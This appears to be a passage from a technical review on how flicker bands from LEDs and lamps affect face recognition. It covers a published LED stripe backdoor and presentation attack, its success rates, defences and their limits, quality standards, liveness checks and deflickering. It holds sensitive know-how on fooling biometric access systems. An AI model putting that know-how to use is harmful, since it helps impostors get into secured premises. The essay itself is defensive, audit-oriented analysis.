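A face recognition system can accept one person as another if strong stripes appear in both the enrolment picture and the later one. Li and colleagues showed this in simulations on public face collections and in a small test with a flickering LED and five volunteers. They suggested that ordinary fluorescent lamps could do the same but didn't test one. Their simulated stripes were much deeper than the bands from a typical tube, so the effect of real office lighting is unknown and probably far smaller.

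### Two routes to a false match

In this attack, the attacker arranges for a victim to enrol in a face recognition system under an LED that flickers too fast to see. The camera records stripes across the victim's face, and the system stores the picture under the victim's correct name. The attacker later faces a camera under similar light, so that both pictures have the same kind of stripes.

Some face recognition systems retrain a classifier when a new person enrols, and the classifier can learn to associate the stripes with that person. Others keep the network fixed and store only the embedding of the enrolment picture. A fixed network may still give two striped pictures similar embeddings because both contain the same pattern.

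Li and colleagues call both versions a backdoor attack. The term suits the version with the retrained classifier better, because in the other version the attacker changes nothing inside the network. The later journal version, *Clean-Label Attack on Face Authentication Systems Through Rolling Shutter Mechanism* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "presentation attack", which means fooling a system through what its camera sees. Wang and colleagues again use specially driven LEDs and add that the attack raises concerns for liveness checks, presumably because the attacker shows the camera a real, living face.

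Under ordinary lamps, the two routes would also need different coincidences. A retrained classifier could go wrong if one person's enrolment pictures had bands and most other people's did not. With a fixed network, the two pictures being compared would only need to have similar bands, which could happen often in a building with one type of lamp.

### When the system retrains on enrolment pictures

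For the retrained classifier, Li and colleagues started with VGGFace, a network trained on 2.6 million face pictures, and gave it a new final layer with one output for each enrolled person. PubFig, a public face collection, supplied 105 people to enrol and 95 to act as attackers. YouTube Faces, also public, supplied 1,283 to enrol and 312 to act as attackers.

In each run, they chose a victim at random, made striped versions of 20 of that person's 40 training pictures, and retrained the network. They then added stripes to the attackers' pictures and counted how many attackers the network identified as the victim within three tries.

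On PubFig, 77% of attackers succeeded with single-colour stripes and 89% with coloured ones, averaged over ten runs. On YouTube Faces, the figures were 73% and 86%. The network still recognised the other enrolled people about as well as before, at roughly 94% on PubFig, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

Allowing three tries makes these figures higher than they would be for a single attempt. If each try is equally likely to succeed, a 77% success rate within three tries implies an average of at least 38% per try. The classifier also has to name one of the enrolled people, even when shown a stranger, so the stripes only had to shift its choice to a particular name on a fixed list. They still clearly had a large effect, because guessing at random among 105 names would pick the victim about 3% of the time in three tries.

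Only the victim had stripes in the training pictures, so the model could also learn to identify the victim from the stripes alone. An office is unlikely to reproduce this, because if everyone enrols under the same flickering tubes, the bands don't distinguish one person from another. Li and colleagues also found that the attack worked better with more striped training pictures, up to about 20, so one banded photograph would probably have less effect.

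### When the network stays fixed

Li and colleagues tested fixed networks on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection that includes picture pairs, some showing the same person and some showing two different people. They added stripes to the first picture in each pair and used it as the enrolment picture. If the second picture showed someone else, they added stripes to it too, again allowing three tries. They set the match threshold so that 0.1% of different-person pairs would match without stripes.

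| System | Different people matched, single-colour stripes | Different people matched, coloured stripes |
|---|---|---|
| SphereFace, a public network | 34% | 82% |
| Baidu, a commercial service | 17% | 88% |
| Clarify, a commercial service | 65% | 85% |

A search program had chosen the stripes so that as many different people as possible would match on SphereFace while their faces stayed detectable. The program did not use the two commercial services, yet the coloured stripes worked slightly better on them than on SphereFace. Networks from different developers therefore seem to share this weakness. The single-colour results vary much more, but they are more relevant here because most lamps produce bands with little or no colour.

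The stripes had to be on the face to have much effect. When Li and colleagues removed them from the background, the success rate fell only from 38% to 35% for single-colour stripes and from 86% to 85% for coloured ones. The attack also still worked when one face was up to a fifth larger or smaller than the other.

Victims could usually still get in under normal light, because their clean pictures matched their striped enrolment pictures 75% to 92% of the time. A simple calculation shows how stripes can make strangers match without stopping people from matching themselves.

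Suppose the embedding of a striped picture is

a × (face part) + b × (stripe part)

where both parts have length 1, they are at right angles, and a² + b² = 1. Systems often compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If two people's face parts have a similarity of 0 and their stripe parts are identical, the similarity of their striped pictures is

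a² × 0 + b² × 1 = b²

With a match threshold of 0.35, the two people match once b² exceeds 0.35. At that point, a is about 0.81, so the victim's clean picture keeps 81% of its usual similarity to the enrolment picture. A similarity of 0.6 would fall to 0.48, still above the threshold. Real embeddings don't divide so neatly, but the calculation shows why a pattern in both pictures can do more damage than a pattern in one.

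*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that a shared pattern can make different people's faces match, though it used printed patches instead of light. An insider enrols while wearing a patch on part of the face, and other people later wear the same patch to match the insider. The attack does not change the network.

For comparison, they designed patches that only the attacker wore, while the insider enrolled with a bare face. On networks not used in the design, these one-sided patches worked between 0.2% and 85% of the time, depending on the network and the face collection. Shared patches worked between 92% and almost 100% of the time.

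A shared patch also hides part of the face, which can make people look more alike even if the patch has no distinctive pattern. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of pictures, each pair showing two different people, and covered the same region of both faces. Covering the eyes and nose raised the similarity considerably, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. In a later test, all 25 combinations of insider and attacker matched on all three access-control devices when the attacker wore a face mask as well as the patch. Without the mask, one device matched only 5 of the 25.

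Flicker bands could work in both ways, by adding a shared pattern and by obscuring detail. But a patch replaces the eyes completely, whereas a dark band from a tube only dims them and leaves their shape visible. The patch experiments therefore help explain the mechanism but don't indicate how strong the effect would be under a lamp.

Li and colleagues chose the stripes for their LED attack using public pictures, then tried them on new volunteers. The attack therefore doesn't require pictures of the attackers, although Chen and colleagues state that it does. If the stripes had to suit particular people, an accidental match under ordinary lamps, which are not tuned to anyone's face, would be much less plausible.

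### Five volunteers and two phones

Li and colleagues photographed the volunteers in office conditions with the Samsung and Huawei phones, about half a metre from the LED. Without stripes, the systems always accepted the right person and never the wrong one. With stripes in both pictures, 10% to 40% of the ten possible pairs of volunteers matched within three tries, depending on the phone, the system and the type of stripe.

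The best result was therefore four pairs out of ten. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, shows how uncertain that is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.4, n is 10, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives a range of about 17% to 69%. For one pair out of ten, the range is about 2% to 40%. The two ranges overlap so much that the test can't show which phone or type of stripe was more vulnerable.

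The real uncertainty is even larger than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes the ten pairs are independent. Each volunteer appears in four pairs, so one unusual face could affect almost half the results. The 40% figure is also the highest of several small tests, so it is probably partly luck. Even so, different people almost never match by chance at a normal threshold, so four matches in ten are good evidence that the stripes had an effect.

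These rates are much lower than those in the simulations with coloured stripes. Li and colleagues suggest several reasons, including sensor noise, differences between the volunteers and the public pictures, and stripes that changed between photographs because the phones adjusted their exposure. Their main simulations also assumed that the LED was the only light, and the attack became less effective when they added steady light. Fang and colleagues' volunteers matched far more often, but the lamp was much closer to their faces.

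Moving the LED away had a similar effect to adding steady light. With the Huawei phone and SphereFace, 20% of pairs matched at 1 metre and none at 1.5 metres. If the steady room light on the face were half as bright as the LED's average light at half a metre, the stripes would have 67% of their full contrast at that distance. Moving the LED to 1.5 metres would cut its light on the face to about a ninth, making the room light 4.5 times as bright as the LED's and reducing the contrast to 18%.

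Ceiling lamps are usually more than 1.5 metres away, but this test doesn't show that they are harmless. The LED's stripes weakened with distance because other sources provided more of the light. If flickering ceiling lamps provide most of the light in the room, their distance alone doesn't weaken the bands. With only ten pairs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%.

### Would ordinary fluorescent lamps be enough?

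Li and colleagues base their claim about fluorescent lamps on simulations at 50 and 60 Hz, the two mains frequencies. They report a relatively high success rate at these frequencies on a fixed network, and conclude that an attacker could use the tubes already in an office. They also tested five frequencies on the retrained classifier, and the table below shows the results. The second column is a separate calculation for their simulated exposure of 1/200 of a second, assuming the light is on for half of each cycle.

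| Simulated flicker | Swing either side of the middle brightness (calculated) | Attack success, PubFig | Attack success, YouTube Faces | Faces detected, PubFig and YouTube Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | 100% | 44% | 9% | 76% and 80% |
| 60 Hz | 100% | 56% | 28% | 78% and 77% |
| 110 Hz | 82% | 81% | 57% | 83% and 66% |
| 220 Hz | 9% | 6% | 6% | Over 99% on both |
| 330 Hz | 21% | 60% | 59% | 98% and 94% |

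Ordinary lamps flicker at twice the mains frequency, 100 or 120 Hz, so the 50 and 60 Hz results have little bearing on them. The closest simulation, at 110 Hz, has higher success rates, so correcting only the frequency would strengthen the claim.

The depth of the simulated stripes also weakens the evidence. The simulated light switched fully on and off, with no other light in the room. By the band formula, a lamp with a modulation depth of 0.3 gives a swing of about 19% under 100 Hz flicker at the same exposure of 1/200 of a second, or 15% under 120 Hz. The simulated stripes at 110 Hz were more than four times as deep as either. Real lamps also brighten and dim more gradually, but this probably matters less here, because the exposure covers about half a flicker cycle and so softens the edges of on-off stripes too.

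The stripes in these tests were probably also strongly coloured, whereas bands from a fluorescent tube have only a slight tint. This is because Li and colleagues changed the frequency but kept the other settings their search had chosen, including the timing offsets between red, green and blue light. As in the main tests on retrained classifiers, only the victim's training pictures had stripes.

The collapse at 220 Hz is probably due to the exposure time, though Li and colleagues don't explain it and this is an inference from their settings. An exposure of 1/200 of a second lasts 1.1 cycles of 220 Hz flicker. Every row therefore gets the same light from one complete cycle, plus a tenth of a cycle in which the light may be on or off. If the light is on for half of each cycle, each row gets between 0.5 and 0.6 of a cycle's worth of full brightness, and the stripes almost disappear.

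The face detection results fit this explanation. Detectors found more than 99% of faces at 220 Hz, more than at any other frequency tested, as expected if the pictures had hardly any stripes. But 220 Hz light is not harmless in general, because it would produce deep stripes at an exposure of 1/1000 of a second.

The 330 Hz result is a reason not to dismiss ordinary lamps just because their bands are faint. About 60% of the attackers succeeded with stripes that had a calculated swing of only about 21%, similar to that of the 0.3 lamp at the same exposure. The swing would be larger if the light was on for less than half of each cycle. The stripes were also narrower than mains bands and probably coloured, and the network had learned to associate them with one person. Still, a retrained classifier can evidently use stripes much fainter than fully black ones.

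The success rates at 50 and 60 Hz are low for such deep stripes, possibly because the stripes were too wide. On the camera from the earlier example, a face 1,000 rows high would contain only two-thirds of a band at 50 Hz, compared with one and a half at 110 Hz. Part of a band looks more like an ordinary shadow and quite different when it moves.

### The position and direction of the bands

Two pictures can have bands of the same width in different places. Li and colleagues shifted the simulated bands in one picture relative to the other and measured the similarity between different people's faces. The similarity was highest when the bands lined up, and it decreased as they moved apart.

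This gives some protection from accidental matches, since the position of real bands is normally random, but each extra try weakens it. For example, suppose two people would match only if their bands lined up to within an eighth of a cycle in either direction. A single picture would have a 25% chance of matching, and with three pictures whose bands were randomly positioned, the chance of at least one match would be 58%.

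A system that checks several video frames and accepts the best match automatically gives people extra tries. At 30 frames a second under 100 Hz flicker, the bands appear in three evenly spaced positions, so the chance in the same example would be 75%. If the camera were synchronised with the mains, two people standing in the same spot would always have matching bands.

Li and colleagues used vertical stripes in their main simulations and were surprised to find that horizontal ones worked better. They suggest that networks keep more horizontal information because faces are symmetrical. Another possible reason is that one horizontal stripe can cover both eyes, the region that mattered most in the patch experiments. However, they searched for new stripe settings for the horizontal test, so the improvement may not come from direction alone.

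### How much does ordinary shared lighting matter?

The nearest evidence from everyday lighting concerns overall brightness rather than bands. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) measured skin brightness in 127,319 mugshot-style photographs taken under consistent indoor lighting, and compared photographs of different people.

False matches were more common when both faces were very dark or both were very bright. With ArcFace, a widely used recognition method, these pairs had 1.2 to 2.8 times the false match rate of pairs of medium brightness, depending on the people's sex and race. With a commercial system, they had 1.1 to 1.7 times the rate. For Caucasian men, the ArcFace rate rose from about 1 in 10,400 for pairs of medium brightness to 1 in 3,900 for very bright pairs. Pairs with one dark face and one bright face falsely matched about half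 as often as pairs of medium brightness.

Wu and colleagues attribute the extra false matches to lost detail, since skin that appears very dark or very bright in an image shows fewer of the features that distinguish people. A deep flicker band could remove detail from its darkest rows in the same way, but the rest of the face would remain well lit. Bands also add a repeated pattern, which overall darkness doesn't. The results are therefore only a rough guide to what lamp flicker might do.

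Similar lighting also makes two pictures of the same person score as more similar. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of pictures of the same woman from the same collection. In the 1,000 pairs from each racial group with the closest match in brightness, average similarity was 4.2% higher than usual for Caucasian women and 1.4% higher for African-American women. The effect is modest. If shared bands raised the scores of both genuine and false pairs, a stricter threshold could remove some of the false matches without rejecting as many genuine ones.

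Everyday lighting raises false matches far less than the attacks do. Shared dark or bright exposure raised them by a factor of less than three, while single-colour stripes on SphereFace raised them from at most 0.3% in three tries to 34%, a factor of more than 100. Bands from an old office tube seem more likely to have an effect close to that of shared exposure than to that of the stripes, but no published experiment has measured it.

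Chen and colleagues surveyed 73 people who had used face recognition, and 35 said that a system had mistaken them for someone else. The answers don't show what caused those mistakes, or how many times each person had used such a system without trouble, so they don't settle the question either.

Researchers could test this directly by photographing the same people under the two matched tubes from the proposed training experiment, one flickering and one nearly steady. With 200 people, there would be 19,900 pairs of different people to compare, but at a normal false match rate of 1 in 10,000 only about two would match. Even if flicker doubled that number, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance, so it would be better to compare the similarity scores of all the pairs, separating those whose bands line up from those whose bands don't. If only the aligned pairs became more similar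 under the flickering tube, the shared pattern would be the likely cause, but if both groups did, lost detail would be the better explanation.

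## How does ordinary lamp flicker complicate running and auditing face recognition?

Rejecting every striped face image would block attacks that use stripes, but it would also turn away people standing under flickering lamps. Li and colleagues point out this problem when they discuss defences against their own LED attack. An auditor could also mistake lamp bands for tampering, and a liveness check could misclassify them as a replayed video. Researchers have measured some effects of computer-drawn stripes on face recognition systems, but apparently none of the effects of real lamp bands.

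### Why most stripe alarms would be false

Suppose a company's cameras take a million pictures of faces in a year. Lamps put stripes on 10,000 of them, and an attacker puts stripes on 10 (all invented numbers). A detector that flags every striped picture and no clean ones raises 10,010 alarms, of which only 10, or 0.1%, involve tampering.

If the system rejects every banded picture, it turns away 1% of captures, and this may affect the same people each time. If all 10,000 banded pictures come from one badly lit entrance that 250 people use, the system rejects each person about 40 times a year. The guards would probably start waving people through, including the attacker.

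A second test could try to separate lamps from tampering. Its value depends on this formula:

odds of tampering after an alarm = odds before × (share of attacks flagged / share of lamp pictures flagged)

Among the striped pictures, there are 10 attacks for every 10,000 lamp pictures. If the second test flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the lamp pictures, it raises 109 alarms, of which 9 are real. About 8% of the flagged pictures are then attacks, compared with 0.1% of all striped pictures, but most alarms are still false. For half the alarms to be real, the test could flag only 9 of the 10,000 lamp pictures while still catching 9 attacks.

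### Telling a lamp from tampering

The flicker frequency is the most obvious clue to whether stripes come from an attack or an ordinary lamp. Li and colleagues' search program selected 345 Hz for single-colour stripes. On the camera from the earlier example, this frequency produces four or five bands across a face, compared with 1.3 from a 100 Hz lamp. But a dimmed LED panel can also pulse at hundreds of hertz, and an attacker could choose a frequency close to that of the mains. Stripes at 110 Hz worked well in the simulations on retrained classifiers.

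A 110 Hz light is hard to distinguish from a 100 Hz lamp in a single picture of a face, but video makes this easier. At 30 frames a second, the bands from the 100 Hz lamp shift by a third of their spacing between frames, while those from the 110 Hz light shift by a third in the opposite direction. A system that saves only one cropped picture loses this information.

With several minutes of video, an analyst could also check whether the flicker follows the small variations in the grid's frequency, as it does for mains lamps but not for an LED that runs on its own clock. A two-second face check is too short to show these variations, which are only a few hundredths of a hertz. The check also can't distinguish such an LED from a lamp on a dimmer that runs on its own clock, as many do.

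The waveform is less helpful. Li and colleagues' single-colour light was on for 39% of each cycle, and an office panel dimmed to 39% by pulsing can have exactly the same waveform.

The stripes that the search program chose were about as deep as those from an old office tube, so depth doesn't separate the two either. The published settings imply that, at the simulated exposure of 1/200 of a second, the brightness of the single-colour stripes varies by about 22% either side of the midpoint. The coloured stripes vary by between 19% and 27%, depending on the colour, compared with 19% for the 100 Hz lamp from the earlier examples.

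Colour is probably the best clue in a single picture to whether stripes come from an attack or an ordinary lamp. In the coloured version of the attack, the red light flickered at 446 Hz, the green at 232 Hz and the blue at 220 Hz, so the red stripes were about half as wide as the others. An ordinary white LED usually produces all its colours from one blue chip and a phosphor coating, so they pulse at the same frequency, but colour-changing bulbs can drive red, green and blue LEDs separately. An attacker can avoid this clue by using single-colour stripes, although these matched fewer people in the simulations.

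Other cameras in the room can also help distinguish an attack from ordinary lamp flicker. A ceiling lamp lights the whole room, so a second rolling-shutter camera should record the same flicker frequency, even if a different line time changes the width of the bands. An LED close to one person's face may leave no trace on a camera across the room. But an ordinary desk lamp may also leave no trace there, and the second camera may have an exposure time that cancels the flicker. Li and colleagues also built a version of their circuit for a household LED bulb, with a Bluetooth module for remote control. If an attacker put such a bulb in a ceiling fitting, all the cameras could record the same flicker frequency.

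Because flicker can be controlled remotely, the timing of the bands is worth checking. If one person's enrolment picture has bands and the pictures taken just before and after it don't, someone may have switched the flicker on for that person. A change in daylight could also make bands appear in only that picture.

Taking a second picture may help more than analyzing the first one further. At an exposure of 1/100 of a second, bands from 100 Hz lamps disappear, while the 345 Hz LED still gives a swing of about 14%. If the new picture has no bands, the system can use it and let the person through. If the bands remain, a lamp flickering at 100 Hz did not cause them, but a dimmed panel could have. This only works if the person stands still long enough to avoid blur.

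### What a search for hidden triggers finds

An auditor can also examine the recognition network itself. Li and colleagues tried two published defences on the retrained PubFig classifier, which had learned to associate stripes with the victim.

For each person the trained network can identify, the first defence, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that makes the network identify pictures of other people as that person. It then trains the network to ignore these patterns. The second, pruning, removes parts of the network that respond unusually strongly to an image.

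| Defence | Attack success, single-colour stripes | Attack success, coloured stripes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 89% |
| Neural Cleanse | 53% | 79% |
| Pruning | About 75% | About 80% |

Neural Cleanse lowered the network's accuracy on other people by less than one percentage point, but most attackers still got through. The patterns it recovered also looked quite different from the stripes, so they would have given an auditor little reason to inspect the lights. This may be because the method favours small patterns, such as stickers, while the stripes cover the whole face.

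The pruning results depend on a threshold. Li and colleagues first set it at the strongest response to clean training pictures, but attack success remained high. The table shows results at 40% of that value. Even lower thresholds stopped more attacks but made the network worse at recognising everyone else.

Both defences work only on a network that chooses from a list of names. They would not help with a fixed network, because it has nothing planted in it to find.

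A trigger search can also flag a network that nobody has tampered with. If only one of a company's 100 employees enrolled under a flickering tube, and the network learned to recognize that employee by the bands, the search could flag the employee's name just as it would after an attack.

The auditor would have found a real weakness, because the system might accept other people under similar lamps as that employee. But the search can't show whether someone created the weakness on purpose. The auditor would need other evidence for that, such as a modified bulb or an unexplained change in the enrolment records.

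A natural-looking detail in a picture can still be a deliberate backdoor trigger. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes attacks that use makeup, hats and glasses. It also reports that one common defence, which looks for training pictures whose features differ from the rest, works poorly against subtle triggers. Lamp flicker could cause the opposite error, where the defence flags a harmless picture because it is the only one from a badly lit room.

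In *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) propose a defence based on their observation that their networks learned to recognise the poisoned identity sooner than the others. During training, they removed the identity that the network recognised best every 500 batches of pictures until they had removed ten, which eliminated the backdoor.

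Only one identity was poisoned, so at least nine of the ten removals were unnecessary. That matters little in a public dataset with thousands of people, but a company can't drop ten of its 100 employees from its face recognition system. Someone who always appears under the same flickering lamp might be among the first removed, because a network may learn the bands faster than the face.

Ordinary accuracy tests can't be relied on to reveal a backdoor. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes how to plant one in liveness checks by altering some of the live faces in the training data. In one test, with half of the live pictures altered, the network accepted the attacker's chosen fake almost every time, while its overall error rate hardly changed.

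Iwamatsu and colleagues compared their method with two others, which left visible stripes on the altered pictures. They note that an administrator might notice the stripes and realise that someone had contaminated the data. Stripes would be a much weaker warning in an archive full of pictures with bands from lamp flicker. An administrator might dismiss the altered pictures as badly lit, or waste time investigating pictures that only had lamp bands.

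The lighting during an audit also matters. Le Roux and colleagues tested a beige sticky note as a physical trigger on ten people. It succeeded up to 70% of the time, but only about 20% of the time when the two pictures were taken on different days, a drop they attribute to changes in conditions such as lighting. When the light itself is the trigger, a test in one room on one day could be even more misleading.

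### Following a striped face through the system

Le Roux and colleagues also tested whole systems that run several networks in sequence. The first network finds the face and marks the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. Software uses these points to straighten and crop the face. A liveness network then accepts or rejects the crop, and another network turns it into an embedding for matching.

One of their triggers was the sine-wave pattern from Barni and colleagues' attack, drawn over the face by computer. The table shows how this pattern affected networks not trained to respond to it. It also includes Li and colleagues' result for Baidu's face detector with single-colour stripes.

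| Stage | Source | Clean faces | Striped faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face detection | Le Roux and colleagues | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Face detection by Baidu | Li and colleagues | Not given | 81% |
| Quality check | Le Roux and colleagues | Not given | 70% |
| Liveness check | Le Roux and colleagues | 90% | 76% |

The first row gives average precision, a score that reflects both missed faces and false detections. The other rows give the share of faces that passed. The quality result comes from a small preliminary test with no figure for clean faces, so we can't tell how many rejections the stripes caused.

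The liveness result is the clearest sign of a practical problem. All the faces in this test belonged to live people, and stripes raised the rejection rate from about 10% to 24%. If we treat average precision as the share of faces detected, as Le Roux and colleagues do, about 89% of clean faces and 73% of striped ones reached matching when there was no quality check.

The stripes also made the crops less accurate. The average error in the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth rose by more than half. A badly straightened face is harder to match, so errors at the first stage could cause some of the matching failures.

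The effect varied widely between tests. In a separate test with the stripes blended in at 16% strength, one liveness network accepted only 22% of striped live faces, compared with 87% of clean ones, and another accepted 60% instead of 96%. The face detector had been through backdoor training, but the stripes only slightly moved the points it marked on each face, so poor cropping probably doesn't explain the result. It is not clear why such faint stripes lowered acceptance so much.

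The liveness networks were much stricter with patches, accepting only about 20% to 22% of live faces wearing one, such as a square or a mask pattern. With stripes, they let most attackers through and more than doubled their rejections of innocent people.

Stripes also caused false matches in the tests with a backdoored liveness network, even though the embedding networks were unmodified. On average, the embedding networks matched 4.4% of pairs of different people when the pictures were clean and 67% when both had stripes. The rate with stripes ranged from about 21% to 96% across networks. The match threshold was loose, since a normal system would accept far fewer than 4.4% of strangers, and the pictures were of printed or replayed faces. Still, the result supports Li and colleagues' finding that shared stripes can fool an unmodified network.

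Le Roux and colleagues consider patterns that cover the whole face hard to use in real life. A flickering LED is one way to produce such a pattern. The figures show that these networks are sensitive to stripes, but not how many people a system would reject under an office lamp, where the bands change position from picture to picture.

### Would a quality check notice the bands?

A quality check is supposed to reject pictures that are too poor for reliable matching. Li and colleagues' striped pictures, on average, easily passed the checks in Baidu's quality tool. They scored 0.08 for blur (maximum 0.7), 0.26 for the most covered part of the face (maximum 0.8), and 124 for illumination (minimum 40).

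If the illumination score is an average over the face, stripes would barely change it, because the bright rows offset the dark ones. The published scores are also averages over many pictures, so individual failures may not show up in them. Baidu's system did not detect a face in almost a fifth of the pictures with single-colour stripes, and Li and colleagues suspect a strict quality check was the cause.

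ISO/IEC 29794-5, the international standard for face image quality, separates an overall quality score from measures of particular aspects, called components. *FaceOracle* (2025) gives illumination uniformity, occlusion, and over- and under-exposure as examples of components that depend on how the picture was taken. None of these components directly measures banding.

A measure of illumination uniformity can miss flicker bands completely. According to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), a 2022 draft of the standard required only a comparison of the left and right sides of the face. Horizontal bands darken both sides equally, so the difference is zero however dark the bands are. OFIQ, open-source software for this standard, would also miss the bands if it uses the draft's comparison.

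An upright phone usually records vertical bands, so the result of the check depends on where they fall on the face. If 1.3 bands fit across the face and brightness varies by 30% above and below the average, the left and right halves can differ by anything from zero to about 23% of the average brightness. The check could therefore reject one picture and pass the next, although neither the lamp nor the person has changed.

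Two earlier standards cover more of the face. ISO/IEC 19794-5:2011 also requires even lighting from top to bottom, and ISO/IEC 39794-5:2019 calls for comparing the forehead, the chin and both cheeks. The four-part comparison should catch mains bands better. With 1.3 bands from the top to the bottom of the face, the forehead and chin are about one band apart and the cheeks are roughly halfway between them, so the cheeks are dark when the forehead and chin are bright.

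Even with this check, an operator can't tell what caused the uneven light, because shadows from a fixed lamp can also make an image fail. The draft's exposure measures can find areas that are much too bright or too dark, so they might catch the nearly black stripes from a dimmed panel but would probably miss the softer bands from an office tube.

### Bands from screens and liveness checks

Someone can try to fool a face recognition system by holding up a phone playing a video of an authorised person, and the phone's screen may itself produce bands in the camera's image. According to Zhu and colleagues, OLED screens, which many phones have, typically pulse, and large LED displays often light only part of the picture at a time, which has the same effect.

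Bands from a screen could therefore help reveal a replayed video, but only if the system can tell them from lamp bands. One clue is their angle, since lamp bands always follow the sensor's rows. A screen that lights its rows in sequence has its own delay from row to row. If the screen is tilted relative to the camera, this delay runs in a different direction from the sensor's, and the bands slant.

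*VDFP* adds that videos of screens often contain thin and thick bands at the same time, although all its real examples come from LED displays rather than phones. Bands suggest a replay if they stop at the edge of a phone, and a lamp if they continue across the wall. Colour is less useful, because Zhu and colleagues found that screen bands mainly change brightness and barely alter colour, and many lamp bands do the same.

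Published liveness checks seem to rely mostly on signs of a screen other than flicker. *Specular- and Diffuse-reflection-based Face Spoofing Detection for Mobile Devices* (2019) lists moiré and differences in surface texture. *Towards Data-Centric Face Anti-Spoofing* (2024) makes artificial replays for training by adding reflections and moiré to pictures of faces. *An Overview of Face Liveness Detection* (2014) describes a check based on an "imaging banding effect", but this term refers to defects in the reproduction of a fake face, not flicker.

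Some of these checks might still react to lamp bands. *Face De-Spoofing* (2018) split pictures of printed and replayed faces into waves of different widths. Visible moiré added peaks among the broad waves, and the screen's pixel grid added peaks among the fine ones. Lamp bands are also broad, so a check for extra peaks in that range could flag them as moiré.

The same could happen with texture-based checks. *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection in Face Recognition* (2026) compares several older techniques, including local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel is lighter or darker than its neighbours. These patterns ignore the size of the difference, so on smooth skin even a change of one or two grey levels per row could alter the result. Another technique in the comparison counts edges in different directions. Soft mains bands should hardly affect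 its counts, but the sharp stripes from a dimmed panel could change them a lot.

A liveness network could also learn to treat screen bands as a sign of a fake face, without its developers intending it. SiW, a public collection that Iwamatsu and colleagues used, contains videos of live people and replays from a laptop, a tablet and two smartphones. If bands are more common in such a collection's replays than in its live videos, a network trained on it might reject a living person under a flickering lamp. The extra rejections that Le Roux and colleagues measured are consistent with this, but the networks may instead have rejected an unfamiliar pattern.

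Infrared cameras avoid much of the problem. Screens give off only visible light, so a face on a screen doesn't appear in an infrared picture. LED and fluorescent office lamps also produce little infrared, so their flicker should barely show. But an infrared camera would not stop an attacker who stands under a flickering LED, because the attacker's real face would still appear in the picture.

### Checks that use reflected light or a pulse

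Some liveness checks measure how a face changes over time, so lamp flicker could interfere with them even if no single picture has visible bands. *Face Flashing* (Tang and Zhou, 2018) describes a check that shows random pictures on the device's screen and analyses the light that the face reflects. A real face reflects each flash immediately. *Deep Learning meets Liveness Detection* (2021) explains that an attacker's screen can't show the right response until its next refresh, and this delay reveals the attack.

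On a typical screen that refreshes 60 times a second, the delay can be up to 17 milliseconds. Mains lamp flicker goes through one or two cycles in that time, so it could obscure the small changes the check looks for. But because the system controls when the screen flashes, it can average over many flashes, which should cancel much of the flicker. Tang and Zhou report 98.8% overall accuracy, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of lamp flicker.

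Other checks look for a pulse. *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) lists the heartbeat, blinking and mouth movements among the signs of life that a system can use. Each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin, which changes the skin's colour, and software can recover this rhythm from video.

Lamp flicker can appear at the same rate as a pulse if the camera's frame rate is slightly off. If a camera delivers 29.7 frames a second instead of 30, a lamp flickering at 120 Hz completes just over four cycles between frames. The extra fraction of a cycle makes the recorded brightness rise and fall 1.2 times a second, or 72 times a minute, which is a normal resting heart rate.

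The flicker could also be strong enough to interfere with a pulse check. If the check averages the brightness of a face with 1.3 bands on it, about a fifth of the bands' brightness variation remains. For an LED at the European flicker limit and a very short exposure, this leaves a variation of about 2%, while a real pulse usually causes a variation of around 1% or less. A printed photograph under such a lamp might appear to have a pulse, or the flicker might hide a living person's pulse.

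A well-designed check should be able to avoid this mistake. Lamp flicker affects the wall as well as the face, and it usually changes all colours by similar amounts, while a pulse shows most clearly in green. Subtracting background changes or comparing colours would therefore remove much of the false signal. An operator could test the check by pointing the camera at a printed face under the building's own lamps and seeing whether the system detects a pulse.

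## Which remedies work after capture, and what do they cost?

Software can remove much of the banding from a picture, especially if it has several frames of the same scene. No published test appears to show that this makes face recognition more accurate under ordinary lamps. In the one test on faces, which used simulated stripes, removing the stripes prevented some false matches but also made the systems reject more genuine matches. If the operator controls the camera, it is usually simpler and safer to retake the picture with an exposure time that cancels the flicker.

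### Why several frames help

A picture records only reflectance multiplied by light, so a value of 0.35 could come from skin that reflects 50% of the light while the lamp is at 70% of its average, or from darker skin that reflects 35% while the lamp is at its average. With a single picture, software has to guess whether a dark forehead is a flicker band, a shadow or the person's own colouring.

*Reducing flicker due to ambient illumination in camera captured images* (Kim, Bengtson and colleagues, 2013) estimates the light from areas of uniform reflectance, such as a plain wall. According to Qu and colleagues, the method performs much worse when the background is complex. A face crop may contain no plain wall, so a system should correct the full image before cropping the face.

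With two frames of a still scene, the reflectance cancels:

frame 1 / frame 2 = (reflectance × light 1) / (reflectance × light 2) = light 1 / light 2

A shadow from a fixed lamp is in the same place in both frames and disappears from this ratio, while a band that has moved remains. Under 100 Hz flicker at 30 frames a second, the bands shift by a third of their spacing between frames, and for a smooth wave

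cos φ + cos(φ + 120°) + cos(φ + 240°) = 0

Averaging three successive frames removes the bands if nothing moves and the software first undoes the gamma correction. Under 120 Hz flicker at the same frame rate, the bands stay in the same place in every frame, so averaging doesn't remove them.

Movement is the main difficulty. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves about 93 millimetres between the first and third frames, more than half the width of a face, so a plain average of the three frames would show three overlapping faces. The software has to separate changes caused by the light from those caused by the person moving.

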